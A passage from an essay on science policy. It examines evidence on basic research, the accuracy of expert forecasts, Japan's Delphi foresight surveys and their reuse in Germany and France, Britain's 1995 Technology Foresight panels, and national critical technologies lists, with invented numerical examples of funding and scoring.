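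The most famous figure comes from a 1976 study of heart and lung medicine, in which Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps classed 62 percent of the articles essential to ten important advances as basic research. They did the study because they feared that politicians would apply the lessons of weapons research to doctors. *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) reconstructs their method. About 40 physicians suggested important advances, and another 40 to 50 specialists voted to produce a top ten, which included open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With the help of consultants, Comroe and Dripps then identified 137 bodies of knowledge that the advances had needed, looked through about 4,000 articles, and picked out 529 as essential.

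The 62 percent is easy to misread, because Comroe and Dripps counted research as basic if it sought the mechanism behind an effect, even when the researcher was trying to cure a disease. A health ministry that directed money towards heart disease could have paid for a good part of it. For an argument about directing research, it matters more that 41 percent of the essential articles, still a large share, contained no suggestion that the work had any bearing on illness.

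Both figures are open to doubt. Richard Smith, later editor of the BMJ, called the study unscientific in 1987 because Comroe and Dripps had not explained how they chose their voters, counted the votes or settled disagreements about which articles were essential. Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies but gave up because they could not find a workable boundary for "essential" knowledge. For example, doctors had known for some time that steroids given before a premature birth help the baby's lungs, but they adopted the treatment widely only after researchers had combined the results of several trials. The statistical method for combining trials was therefore essential too, and the same reasoning could extend the list with no obvious limit.

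Grant and colleagues instead traced citations. Starting from recent papers on five advances, they collected the articles those papers cited, kept the most cited 5 percent, and repeated this until they had four generations. Between 2 and 21 percent of this research was basic, with a lag of about 17 years. They rightly warned readers not to make too much of these figures, because clinicians tend to cite other clinicians and the method would probably miss a physicist's contribution. According to Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous*, the team did not dispute the main point of the original argument. Speaking of Research's *In defense of "The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science"* (2010) called the gaps in the original minor and said a reasonable person could fill them in, although Grant and colleagues had already tried to do so.

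Estimates of basic research's share run from almost nothing to about 70 percent, depending largely on how far back the investigators looked and what they called basic. Even a reliable figure would not help much with choosing fields. A funder needs to know how many fields that once looked promising came to nothing, and these studies cannot show that because they all began with successes and worked backwards. Later trials comparing directed with open funding at least began with the funding and followed it forward. The most encouraging result for Irvine and Martin is the nine-year lag for basic research on assigned problems, which is close to what they meant by strategic research. It suggests that such research can produce useful results within the period a foresight exercise covers, at least when the customer is an army with clear requirements.

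### How well did the experts see ahead?

Project Hindsight also produced evidence about prediction. In at least three cases, including the C-141 and the LANCE missile, the military began development after experts had assured it that the necessary science and technology already existed. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering found that these assurances were wrong. For LANCE, about 41 percent of the events happened after development had started. The experts were engineers looking a few years ahead at machines they had specified themselves, which is far easier than ranking whole fields of science over 20 years.

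Isenson also reported that a significant number of the important scientific contributions came from people who were not recognised experts at the time. He found a common pattern in a sample of these cases. Other researchers knew about the work but disagreed sharply about whether the approach had merit, and the person who turned out to be right left the group and found money elsewhere. He concluded that every scientific discipline needs several independent sources of funds. A foresight panel consists of recognised experts more or less by definition, and if it had controlled all the money, these people would have had no other source of funds.

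A research field's failure can be as hard to recognise as its promise. A reader's letter in Physics Today's *Readers' perspectives highlight vagaries of progress in science* describes an American research programme on shale gas that closed in the early 1990s after mostly unsuccessful attempts. The writer had published measurements suggesting that one formation, the Marcellus, might hold much more gas than official estimates, but hardly anyone noticed. Some 25 years later, better horizontal drilling and fracturing had made shale gas a major source of energy. Both supporters and critics of picking winners can cite this case, because the government picked a winner but then failed to recognise it, as its success depended on progress in another technology.

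None of this favours responsive funding in particular, because a panel that reads grant applications is also guessing which work will succeed, and may also turn away the unrecognised expert. But a mistaken grant decision affects only one project, and the applicant can try another funder, whereas a mistaken national priority can affect a whole field for years.

### Who does the choosing

Foresight exercises need people who understand the fields being assessed, and most of those people work in them. In 1998 Physics World advised physicists to exert as much influence as possible on the exercises then under way, and to interpret the resulting reports "in the widest and most creative manner possible". This was sensible advice for physicists, but if chemists and biologists followed it too, the priorities would partly reflect which discipline lobbied best.

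Something like this seems to have happened in the United States, where panels have drawn up lists of "critical technologies", those considered most important to the country. The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment (NNCTA), a group of American researchers working on better methods, judged that such lists had often reflected little more than stakeholders' interests. Miles records a rude acronym for the small expert panel, BOGSAT, which stands for "bunch of guys sat around a table". Large, established fields have plenty of professors who could sit on such a panel, but a field that will matter in 20 years may not have any yet.

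Interest groups also influence funding when there is no foresight exercise. ACARD's members defended their favourite programmes in private for years, and a budget that repeats last year's shares favours whoever did well in the past. Polanyi's "republic of science" deliberately puts established scientists in charge. A large consultation at least includes people who are not usually consulted, and if the organisers publish their criteria, researchers whose field is not chosen can challenge the reasoning.

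This reply works best when the exercise really is open. Otherwise the exercise can make things worse, because a lobby that gets its subject onto an official list can cite that list to the finance ministry. Havas and colleagues describe policy-makers as, at best, mediators of decisions that many parties negotiate. That is realistic, but the result depends on bargaining strength as well as evidence, and an outsider reading the list can't tell how much each contributed.

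### The same list everywhere

Foresight exercises in different countries mostly reach the same answers, which suggests that they don't match opportunities to each country's particular strengths. Falck and Falk (2024), in *Focus on Critical Key Technologies*, compared the technology priorities of Germany, the European Union, the United States, China, Japan and South Korea, and found that they concentrated largely on the same fields despite their different competences. Physics World had noticed in 1998 that foresight exercises around the world covered much the same sectors. This similarity affects research because governments now use such lists as a reference for funding decisions, as the University of Marburg's *A comparative overview of critical technology lists* (2026) notes.

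Six governments that all conclude semiconductors matter may hold considerably fewer than six independent opinions, because they read each other's reports, and France and Germany began by reusing a Japanese survey. If each had examined the evidence separately, their agreement would probably mean that semiconductors do matter. Agreement also undermines the main British argument for foresight, that a small country should be selective, because small countries that all select the same fields have not specialised.

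A government might still have good reasons to prioritize the same fields as everyone else. Falck and Falk define technological sovereignty as a country's ability to guarantee itself access to key technologies at all times. A country that fears losing its supply of chips gains some security from having its own chip researchers, even if they discover nothing that Korean researchers don't already know. It may also need them to understand what the Korean researchers have discovered. Sharing a list of priorities with other countries does little harm when the aim is this kind of insurance, but the argument does not support the claim that foresight finds opportunities others have missed.

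### How good the guess has to be

Critics are right that nobody can identify the best fields reliably. Whether this rules out choosing depends on how much money follows the choice, as an invented example shows. A funder has £100 million to divide among ten fields. Two of them have a value of 5 and the other eight a value of 1, but the funder doesn't know which are which. The benefit from each field is

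benefit = value × √(spending in £ million)

Benefit grows with the square root of funding, so a field with four times the money produces only twice the benefit. If the funder gives each field £10 million, the total benefit is (5 + 5 + 8) × √10, or 56.9.

Now the funder asks a panel to choose three fields. The table shows the total benefit for different numbers of winners among the three. The last column shows how many winners the panel must pick on average to match the equal split. A panel choosing at random would pick 0.6 on average.

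| Policy | No winners | One winner | Both winners | Average needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All £100m to the three | 17.3 | 40.4 | 63.5 | 1.71 |
| £50m equally, £50m to the three | 47.5 | 57.2 | 66.9 | 0.97 |
| £90m equally, £10m to the three | 55.5 | 57.6 | 59.6 | 0.68 |

A funder who bets everything on a panel's choices needs a remarkably good panel. A panel that always found exactly one of the two winners would do well ahead of chance, yet a funder who trusted it completely would get 40.4, less than from splitting the money equally. The same panel is just good enough for a funder who holds back half the money, and comfortably good enough for one who moves only a tenth. If the funder moves only a very small share, the panel just has to do better than chance.

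The half-and-half policy beats the full bet even when the panel finds both winners, because the bet spends a third of the money on a mediocre field and nothing on seven others, where the first few million pounds would have done the most good. A funder with perfect knowledge would still fund every field, giving about £43 million to each winner and £1.7 million to each of the rest, for a total of 76.2.

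This weakly supports a modest tilt. With half the money divided equally and one winner found, the gain over the equal split is less than half of one percent, and the exercise could easily cost more than that. A panel no better than chance would lose the funder about 6 percent on average. The example also favors foresight by assuming that the best fields are five times as valuable as the others. If they were only twice as valuable, the half-and-half policy would need a panel that found 1.6 of the two winners on average. The panel must also rank fields accurately, which is different from the accuracy measured in survey forecasts. Experts can correctly predict the date of a malaria vaccine without knowing whether malaria research deserves more money than battery research.

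The answer changes if returns do not diminish, so that the last million buys as much as the first and the benefit is value multiplied by spending. The equal split now yields 180. Betting everything yields 100, 233 or 367 with none, one or both of the winners, and the half-and-half policy yields 140, 207 or 273. Both policies match the equal split if they pick an average of 0.6 winners, which is what choosing at random would achieve. Any skill above chance therefore justifies not just a tilt but the full bet, unless the funder is especially anxious to avoid the worst case. Spreading the money thinly is even worse where a field produces nothing until it has a telescope or a large laboratory.

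Real fields probably show both patterns. Returns may rise until a group has the equipment and people it needs, then fall as the funder works down from the best proposals to the merely good ones. High-energy physics often resembles the first stage, while Polanyi's individual professors choosing their own problems resemble the second. A funder therefore needs to know something about costs in each field before deciding how far to trust a panel.

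The formula also gives some support to the convergence objection. Suppose benefits depend on total world spending, and other countries already spend £900 million on a field of value 5. Another £10 million there adds about 0.8. The same £10 million adds 1.3 in a field of value 1 where the world spends only £10 million. The extra money would therefore do more good in the less valuable field, even if the panel had ranked the two fields' values correctly.

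## How a Delphi survey collects expert judgement

Japan's national surveys use the Delphi method. The organisers give the same experts the same questionnaire at least twice, and show them how the group answered the first time before they answer again. Kuwahara, Yuasa and colleagues (1994), in *Outlook for Japanese and German Future Technology*, trace the method to the RAND Corporation, an American research company that developed it in the 1950s. A philosopher on RAND's staff named it after the Greek oracle. Researchers tried to predict the winners of horse races in an early experiment in 1948, but no record of their accuracy survives.

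With Delphi, RAND wanted to make better use of the way experts influence each other in groups. People who have defended a view in a meeting may find it embarrassing to give it up, but they can change an answer on paper without losing face. Kuwahara and colleagues, who ran the Japanese and German surveys, reviewed the mostly American research on how well the method works. Methods that let group members influence each other did better than individuals working separately, but Delphi was no more accurate than other ways of forming a group opinion. They defended it mainly because they lacked an alternative. Patent statistics help for about five years ahead, and forecasts for 20 or 30 years have little basis other than specialists' estimates.

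### Writing the topics

The questionnaire is a list of topics, each stating one future development for the experts to rate and date. For the fifth Japanese survey, published in 1992, the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) formed a committee of 30 experts, who divided science and technology into 16 areas. Thirteen subcommittees of five to ten experts then wrote 1,149 topics.

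Most topics contained one of four terms for the stage of progress. "Elucidation" meant that scientists had explained a principle or phenomenon. "Development" meant reaching a technical goal, such as a first prototype, "practical use" meant a first version that made economic sense, and "widespread use" meant that it had become common. A date is hard to interpret without one of these terms, because decades can separate a prototype from a common product. Of the 1,146 topics that Germany later reused, 476 came under practical use and only 87 under elucidation. The survey was mostly about inventions, so respondents had few chances to say which basic research looked promising.

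Good topics are hard to write. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reproduces a topic from the same survey that describes early detection and better public knowledge raising average five-year survival for all cancers above 70 percent. An expert who expected better drugs to raise survival instead had no good way to answer.

Respondents also can't rate a topic that nobody put on the list. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) searched the surveys for topics that mention artificial intelligence in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, and found 13 in the 1987 survey, 14 in 1992, one in 2005, none in 2010 and 44 in 2025. The search would have missed topics that described the technology in other words, but the pattern follows the booms and slumps in AI research fairly closely. The panels for the 2010 survey dropped the subject just as its third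 boom was starting, and the thousands of respondents could not correct them.

For its eleventh survey, NISTEP tried to give its topic writers more material by using software to collect text from parliamentary minutes, research press releases and the themes of competitive research funds (*The 11th Science and Technology Foresight*, 2019). After the panels had written their topics, NISTEP also analysed text with AI-related techniques to extract areas that cut across fields (Gamo, Koshiba and Omoe, *AI関連技術を活用したクローズアップ科学技術領域の抽出*, 2019). It combined this analysis with experts' judgement and chose eight such areas.

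The software can help with subjects that fall between two committees' remits. It is less likely to correct the committees' outlook, because press releases and funded projects reflect what researchers and ministries already favour. A more promising source of surprises is a questionnaire that NISTEP began in the winter of 2020–21 and planned to repeat every year. A network of specialists describe, in their own words, up to three technologies they are watching, and the next survey's topic writers receive the answers. Just over half of the 1,914 specialists replied the first time.

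### One topic through two rounds

An invented example shows what happens to a topic. Suppose the statement is "Practical use of a blood test that detects most cancers before symptoms appear", and 12 experts answer in 2025. They first rate its importance. The eleventh survey scored "very high" as 2, "high" as 1, "neither" as 0, "low" as −1 and "very low" as −2. If five experts choose "very high", four "high", two "neither" and one "low", the topic's score is

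(5 × 2 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 0 − 1 × 1) ÷ 12 = 1.08

The experts also say whether the test will ever come into use and, if so, when.

| Expert | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K | L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round one | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 | 2035 | 2038 | 2040 | 2045 | 2050 | 2055 | Never |
| Round two | 2029 | 2034 | 2035 | 2035 | 2035 | 2037 | 2038 | 2040 | 2040 | 2042 | 2055 | Never |

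The organisers put the eleven dates in order. The sixth is the median, 2035. The third and ninth are the quartiles, 2031 and 2045, so the middle half of the answers covers 14 years. The experts receive these three figures with the second questionnaire. B, C and D see that most of their colleagues expect a longer wait, so they choose later dates. F had agreed with the median but sees that about a quarter of the group expects nothing before 2045, and adds two years. I and J choose earlier dates. The others keep their original dates.

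The median is now 2037 and the quartiles are 2035 and 2040. The gap between the quartiles has shrunk from 14 years to five, although the experts have learned nothing new about blood tests except one another's opinions.

The results table then gives the topic one line, with an importance of 1.08 (if nobody has changed that answer) and a median date of 2037. The line doesn't show that respondent A expected the test in 2029, perhaps because A had seen an unpublished trial. Respondent L's "never" doesn't affect the median, because only people who expect the development give a date. Readers therefore also need to know how many respondents answered "never" or "don't know".

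### Half a century of surveys

The table shows the size of the surveys over time. For the fifth, tenth and eleventh it counts answers to the second questionnaire.

| Survey | Published | Topics | Experts who answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1971 | 644 | 2,482 |
| Second | 1977 | 656 | 1,316 |
| Third | 1982 | 800 | 1,727 |
| Fourth | 1987 | 1,071 | 2,007 |
| Fifth | 1992 | 1,149 | 2,385 |
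| Tenth | 2015 | 932 | 1,933 |
| Eleventh | 2019 | 702 | 5,352 |
| Twelfth | 2025 | about 836 | more than 4,700 |

Japan kept forecasting after the oil crisis had discredited the practice elsewhere. According to Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, the Japanese concluded that an unpredictable future made it more important to keep their information up to date. The early surveys had no explicit role in policy, but Cuhls traces at least one decision to them. In 1972, government ministries clearly signalled to companies that they should bet on the fax machine.

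The organisers added other methods from the seventh survey onwards. For the seventh, committees from the cultural and social sciences considered what society would need. From the eighth, respondents were asked for two dates, one for when a technology would work and another for when people could use it. The organisers also worried that Delphi produced too much consensus, so for the eighth survey they invited distinguished researchers to write scenarios. NISTEP moved the survey online with the tenth to save money.

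The twelfth survey ran in 2024. NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い*, the invitation to respondents, announced about 836 topics in eight fields, with a horizon of 2055. The first questionnaire was open from 20 June to 31 July, and NISTEP scheduled the second for August and September. The results came out in May 2025 as NISTEP's *科学技術等の中長期的な将来予測に関するアンケート調査 (デルファイ調査)* (2025), and a summary report on the whole exercise followed in March 2026. The science journalist Koiwai (2026), in *融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測*, lists the five topics with the highest importance:

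- reusing more of the materials in battery manufacturing (1.95)
- managing urban floods caused by sudden torrential rain (1.89)
- detecting that a river embankment is about to fail (1.87)
- keeping intruders out of the control systems of infrastructure, cars and personal devices (1.85)
- forecasting weather and disaster risk in fine detail (1.81)

The highest possible score is 2, so these topics are nearly tied at the top of the scale, and their order means little. Only the fourth was also in the top ten when NISTEP repeated the previous survey in 2021.

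NISTEP ran that extra survey because of Covid. The score for a lightweight sensor for detecting infections rose from 1.00 in 2019 to 1.44 in 2021, when it ranked sixth. Part of this rise was sensible, since a pandemic is evidence about the risk of future ones. But the question was about the society Japan should want in 30 years, and the answers seem to have depended heavily on the events of the previous two years.

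### How far people change their answers

Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, measured the second round's effect on the tenth survey's 932 topics. The table gives their results for the two dates. They counted a median or range as changed if it moved by more than a year.

| | Technology works | In use in society |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual dates left unchanged | 85% | 82% |
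| Topics whose median moved later | 22% | 25% |
| Topics whose median moved earlier | 6% | 6% |
| Topics whose middle range narrowed | 41% | 57% |
| Topics whose middle range widened | 9% | 9% |

Most people kept their dates, and far fewer changed them than in the invented example. Those who did usually moved towards the most common answer. The typical delay was two or three years, which suggests that first answers are a little optimistic, or at least that experts become more cautious when they see what others think.

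Importance ratings hardly changed between the two rounds. Respondents left 96 percent of them unchanged, and the average shifted by less than 0.3 on a four-point scale in 98 percent of topics. Yokoo and Koshiba concluded that the rounds were equivalent for everything except dates, though they thought repetition could still be useful for emerging subjects, where few people can answer with confidence. A government choosing between fields cares more about importance than dates, so one questionnaire would have served it almost as well as two.

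Some of the movement between rounds occurred because people dropped out, and their first answers had differed noticeably from those of the people who stayed. Only 45 percent of first-round respondents answered again, compared with more than 80 percent in earlier surveys, and the average number of replies per topic fell from 64 to 29. When Yokoo and Koshiba looked only at people who answered twice, the range still narrowed in 40 to 50 percent of topics, so most of the convergence seems to have come from people changing their minds.

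The dates are also less precise than they look. Of the 931 topics with figures for both rounds, 607 had a first-round median of exactly 2020 or 2025 for when the technology would work. The experts were evidently thinking in round numbers. According to MEXT, the Japanese science ministry, respondents to the eleventh survey chose a five-year band instead. NISTEP's summary still gives single years, such as 2029 for robots that replace human farm workers.

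Agreement can also come from pressure. Kuwahara and colleagues describe how respondents who are unsure of an answer use the group's average as an "anchor". In the few studies that went on to a third or fourth round, respondents whose answers stayed far from the group's often dropped out, and others changed their answers against their convictions to end the questioning. This is a good reason to stop after two rounds. A narrow range of answers may mean that the evidence favours one answer, or just that nobody felt sure enough to disagree.

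Some respondents may also exaggerate if they think the survey will affect policy. The median gives some protection against this, since K could have answered 2155 in the example without changing it. Importance scores lack this protection because they are averages. If everyone who works on a topic rates it "very high", its score rises, and funders are most likely to use those ratings.

The most serious complaint about Delphi is that it hides the opinions of a well-informed minority. Yokoo and Koshiba report that a few months before the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in 1986, some survey responses suggested that such materials might arrive early, but the combined results did not reflect this. Yokoo gives cloning as another example. Experts in the sixth survey expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015, but almost immediately after the survey, in February 1997, scientists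 announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. This example is weaker because it doesn't show that a minority of the experts had expected cloning sooner.

The median would have hidden the superconductor comments even after one round, and a second round makes this loss worse. For the tenth survey, NISTEP based its analysis on the first-round answers to keep a wider range of views. Publishing the dissenting comments alongside the median is a more direct remedy, though readers may not look at them. In a survey of people who had bought the fourth report, 76 percent said they had used its dates and 18 percent its minority comments.

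### Specialists and everyone else

More than 4,000 people answered the tenth survey's first questionnaire, but few knew any given topic well. Respondents rated their own expertise on each topic and skipped those where they said they had none. Of those who answered, roughly 60 percent rated their expertise low and only 10 to 20 percent rated it high. The average topic drew 64 replies in the first round, so between 6 and 13 came from people who rated their expertise high. In the second round, that number fell to between 3 and 6.

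Whether to discard answers from people with less expertise is disputed. In *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997) examined the fifth survey, which included both specialists and less expert respondents, and concluded that surveying only experts would make it more reliable. They could not have checked most of the forecasts against events, because the forecasts extended to 2020.

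Kuwahara and colleagues argued for including well-informed people who do not work on the subject, because specialists tend to be too optimistic about it. They cited more than 100 interviews in which experts were found to be biased towards their own specialism, especially in less innovative areas. In one experiment, adding an especially knowledgeable expert to a group made the group's estimates worse. Including non-specialists seems the better policy for rating importance, where specialists have an interest in the answer. The argument for relying on specialists is stronger for predicting dates, since an outsider may not know which technical problems remain. A survey can ask everyone and publish the specialists' answers separately.

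Topics in different fields are harder to compare. Half of the tenth survey's first-round respondents answered questions in only one of its 84 subfields, and three-quarters stayed within one of its eight fields. If a battery topic scores higher than a drug topic, this is mostly because battery researchers rated batteries more generously than medical researchers rated drugs, and few people compared the two. The US National Institutes of Health had the same problem with scores from different review panels, and a second survey round does not solve it.

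The mix of respondents has also changed. In the fifth survey, 38 percent worked for private companies and 37 percent for universities. In the first round of the eleventh, MEXT counted 11 percent from companies and 69 percent from universities. Irvine and Martin had admired the Japanese system partly because it collected what firms knew and intended, and a survey answered largely by academics will capture much less of that.

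### Japanese questions in Germany and France

In the early 1990s the German research ministry had the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research repeat Japan's fifth survey in Germany. The institute dropped three topics as unsuitable and translated the other 1,146. It kept the wording as close to the original as it could, because after any change no one could tell whether a difference in the answers came from the experts or from the question. It finished the survey before the Japanese results came out in English, so that German respondents could not copy them.

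Translating the Japanese topics into German was slow and difficult. Specialists in each field revised the first German version, but they knew no Japanese, so a scholar of Japan translated their text back to check that the meaning had not changed. The German version replaced Tokyo Bay with the Rhine. One topic described a capsule that makes people younger while they sleep, and the Japanese word for "capsule" could have meant either a pill or a sleeping chamber. The team chose the chamber because someone had heard of a Japanese project to build one. Another topic called for the "totally" loss-free use of energy. Some German experts took this to mean a perpetual-motion machine and either refused to answer or ticked "never".

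The German institute wrote to 3,534 people, and 1,056 of them (30 percent) replied. In Japan, where many people had taken part before, 83 percent had replied. Only 22 Germans completed both rounds on particle physics. Experts in the two countries broadly agreed on which developments were important and when they would come. This agreement is evidence for the forecasts because the Germans had not seen the Japanese answers. It is only mild evidence because both groups had read much of the same science and the Germans were answering questions that Japanese committees had written.

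Some German observers thought the method suited Japan but not Europe, partly because scientists in Germany had so much freedom. The institute responded by taking a larger role in setting the questions. The two countries shared only about 30 percent of the topics in the sixth survey.

The Japanese survey met more resistance in France, where people suspected it would reveal French research to Japan. The suspicion had some basis, because the questionnaire asked when technologies would arrive and what stood in their way, and a researcher working on one of them might well give something away by answering candidly. Japanese firms accepted the risk because the exercise was their own and they expected to learn as much from it as they revealed. The French had less reason to expect that from a questionnaire designed around Japan's industries.

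### The British dispute

The British government used its Delphi survey differently. It had appointed 15 panels to recommend priorities, and the Office of Science and Technology made the survey compulsory for all of them. Respondents considered statements such as one about software that recognises more than 99 percent of words in continuous handwriting. According to POST's *Science Shaping the Future?* (1997), the survey brought thousands of people into the programme, but many found the process "very cumbersome" and the panels made little use of the results.

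By 1997 the government was planning another round of foresight, and people disagreed about whether to repeat the survey. Supporters told POST that it was still giving useful insights to individual companies as well as to panels. Opponents thought it took far more time and money than it was worth.

Both sides could have been right, because they had different readers in mind. A company that has held no consultation of its own may learn a good deal from a table of dates. Among Japanese buyers of the fourth report, 61 percent called its information useful to a certain degree and only 12 percent called it very useful. A British panel was also holding workshops and consulting experts directly, so it could hear the reasons behind their opinions, which a median doesn't include. The survey's main advantage for the panels was that it reached thousands of people they would never meet. If a panel ignored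 the answers, its priorities still came from its own members and the people they chose to consult.

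## How panels turn judgements into a priority list

In 1992 officials at Britain's new Office of Science and Technology (OST) wanted a ranked list of emerging generic technologies. They hired PREST, a science policy institute at the University of Manchester, and the firm PA Consulting to work out how to make one, and their advice led to the Technology Foresight Programme. Georghiou and Keenan (1999), in *Role and Effects of Foresight in the United Kingdom*, found no document that explained what the list was for, though officials said they had hoped it would guide government spending. Both worked at PREST and had reason to favour the programme, so their criticisms of it carry some weight.

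### Fifteen panels and nine months

William Stewart, the chief scientific adviser, chaired a steering group that oversaw 15 panels, each covering part of the economy, such as chemicals, financial services or transport. The group had debated whether to organise the panels by scientific field or by industry. It settled on a mixture and gave a good deal of weight to the views of the Department of Trade and Industry and other ministries, which would have to act on the results.

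The organisers wanted to reach beyond the government's regular advisers, so they asked people to name experts, a method called co-nomination. This produced 6,000 names, and nominations from ministries and research councils brought the pool to about 10,000. Each panel had 15 to 20 unpaid members, mainly from industry. The organisers had told them to expect about one day of work a month, but some chairmen worked every weekend. Ministers wanted the results for a strategy document due in May 1995, which left the panels about nine months.

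POST lists the questions that the panels had to address:

- What social, economic, environmental and market trends are likely over the next 10 to 20 years?
- Which areas of research would best address those trends?
- How can public money best sustain a science base that supports national wealth and the quality of life?
- Should the panel take regulation, skills and education into account?

The panels held workshops, consulted their sectors, took part in the compulsory Delphi survey and published their reports in the spring of 1995. Together they made more than 360 recommendations, though the exact number is uncertain, as a minister told Parliament that October that there were some 400 (Hansard, 1995). He added that one of the transport panel's priorities, the "foresight vehicle", had already turned into 15 themes for collaborative projects.

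### Scoring by attractiveness and feasibility

The organisers gave the panels six criteria, arranged under two headings:

| Heading | Criteria |
| --- | --- |
| Attractiveness | Economic and social needs; scientific and technological opportunities |
| Feasibility | Britain's potential to exploit the opportunities; its scientific and technological strengths; the cost of investing; the time until the technology becomes available |

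Gassler, Polt and colleagues (2004) describe the intended scoring method in *Priorities in Science & Technology Policy*. Panel members voted on each area against the criteria, plotted the results by attractiveness and feasibility, and took the areas that did well on both as national priorities.

The difficulty comes when an area does well on only one axis. Suppose a panel scores four fields out of ten on each and combines the scores with the formula

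score = *w* × attractiveness + (1 − *w*) × feasibility

where *w* is the weight on attractiveness. The table shows the invented scores and the result for three choices of *w*.

| Field | Attractiveness | Feasibility | *w* = 1/2 | *w* = 1/3 | *w* = 2/3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catalysis | 6 | 8 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Gene therapy | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Fusion power | 10 | 2 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
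| Food packaging | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 4.3 |

If there is money for two fields, a panel that weights feasibility and attractiveness equally chooses catalysis and gene therapy. A panel that cares more about feasibility chooses catalysis and food packaging, and one that cares more about attractiveness chooses fusion power and gene therapy. Each of the four fields is chosen under some weighting, even though the judgements of the fields stay the same. A small change in the weights can be enough to change the ranking. When *w* is 0.6, catalysis, gene therapy and fusion power all score 6.8, and any further increase reverses the order they had below 0.6.

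A panel can choose its weights by accident. Four of the six British criteria concern feasibility, so a panel that averaged all six would give feasibility twice the weight of attractiveness. Using a chart instead of a single score doesn't avoid the problem, because deciding which part of the chart counts as favourable means making the same trade-off by eye. A panel could also multiply the attractiveness and feasibility scores, which makes sense if feasibility stands for the chance of success. Catalysis then scores 48, gene therapy 40, fusion power 20 and food packaging 18.

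None of the six criteria covers what extra public money would achieve in a field that others already fund generously. A later British list came closer to covering this. In 2004 the Department of Trade and Industry told its new Technology Strategy Board to consider whether the market was failing to support a technology and whether government could do anything effective about it.

According to Georghiou and Keenan, most of the panels said they followed the criteria but made little use of them. Some used other checklists, such as a table of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. Others said their priorities were obvious because the same subjects kept coming up in their consultations, but this may only mean that many people worked on them.

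Ben Gill, deputy president of the National Farmers' Union and a member of the agriculture panel, complained in Times Higher Education in 1995 that the panel had to finish its report too fast to weigh priorities against each other, so the report became a "catch-all". He also thought co-nomination had started badly because few people in some parts of his sector understood what the organisers wanted, and the nominations left gaps that took time to fill.

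The Health and Life Sciences panel considered what its advice would add. It listed only the gaps and left out important areas that were already developing well, assuming funders would go on supporting them. This was sensible, but it made the panel's list hard to combine with the others. A minister who found a field missing couldn't tell whether the panel thought it unpromising or so promising that it was already well funded.

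### From 360 recommendations to 27 priorities

The government-appointed steering group then had to draw national priorities from the 15 reports. Officials no longer wanted just a list of generic technologies, which they suspected would look like every other country's and be too vague to act on. They asked the group to pick a small set of "super-priorities" from the panels' recommendations instead. The members refused because they did not think they knew enough to compare recommendations from different sectors, which was essentially Polanyi's objection.

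The group went back to generic technologies. Times Higher Education obtained details of its voting paper, dated March 1995, which listed more than 20 of them, including optical technology, software engineering, bioinformatics and what the newspaper printed as "new technology". Members rated the attractiveness of each over the next 15 to 20 years by choosing one of six statements, from "absolutely vital" through "moderately attractive" to "do not know". They rated nearly 20 other matters in the same way, such as transport links and long-term finance for innovation. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, so a member could apparently rate every item "absolutely vital".

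The group published its report in May 1995, with 27 generic priorities. Times Higher Education's *Foresight's six of the best* (1995) gives the six themes that covered them:

- materials
- genetic engineering
- production and processing technology
- a cleaner, more sustainable world
- communications and computing
- the effect of demographic change on new markets

Little applied research in 1995 seems to have fallen outside all six. The 27 individual priorities were narrower, but some were as broad as energy technology. Georghiou and Keenan say that the 27 captured much of what British researchers were already doing, and that the steering group sorted them into three categories by whether their importance was immediate or emerging, rather than really ranking them.

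Gassler and colleagues trace the problem to the panels' reports, which mixed broad and narrow priorities, often within a single report. The steering group could not rank a new kind of car against a whole branch of chemistry, so it used headings broad enough to cover both. These were "so broad as to be useless as guideposts for funding", and funders found the panels' own priorities more useful. Keenan (2003), in *Identifying emerging generic technologies at the national level*, concluded that people had mostly ignored the generic themes. Keenan contributed to all three of these works, so their shared view is well informed but not independently confirmed.

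Comparing the panels did produce some useful evidence. In May 1995 the science minister, David Hunt, told Parliament about a new research programme on applied biocatalysis, the industrial use of enzymes and similar agents to speed up reactions. He said that three panels had singled out the subject (Hansard, 1995). The panels generally worked independently, so their agreement carries some weight. But relying on such agreement favours technologies with uses in many industries over those that might transform one.

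### Critical technologies lists

Many governments have drawn up lists of critical technologies by a simpler method. A panel, usually with a small staff, collects candidates, agrees on criteria, judges each candidate against them and cuts the list to a manageable length. This takes less time than consulting 10,000 people and gives the panel more control over how broad each entry is, but the list depends more on who sits on the panel.

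The United States produced several such lists in the 1990s, although *Technology foresight: types and methods* notes that the country "distinctly avoids" central planning of science and technology. In 1991, the first report of its National Critical Technologies Panel named 22 technologies under six headings: materials, manufacturing, information and communications, biotechnology and life sciences, aeronautics and surface transport, and energy and the environment. Five of these headings correspond closely to British themes of 1995, so the officials who expected an unoriginal list were right.

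Physics World reported in 1998 that the American list was said to lack influence because academics dominated the group that prepared it. Industry groups' road maps for semiconductors and optoelectronics had done better because each concentrated on what one industry had to do to survive and prosper. The people who write a road map already agree on the goal and only have to work out how to reach it. They don't have to decide whether semiconductors matter more than vaccines, which is the choice a national list is meant to inform.

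The French industry ministry made its lists of key technologies more specific, and those of 1995 and 2000 each had more than 100 entries. Korea also went into much more detail than most countries, choosing ten priority industries and 80 target technologies in 2003. Luxembourg's national exercise of 2006–07 reduced 25 research domains to 19, so more than three-quarters of the candidates became priorities.

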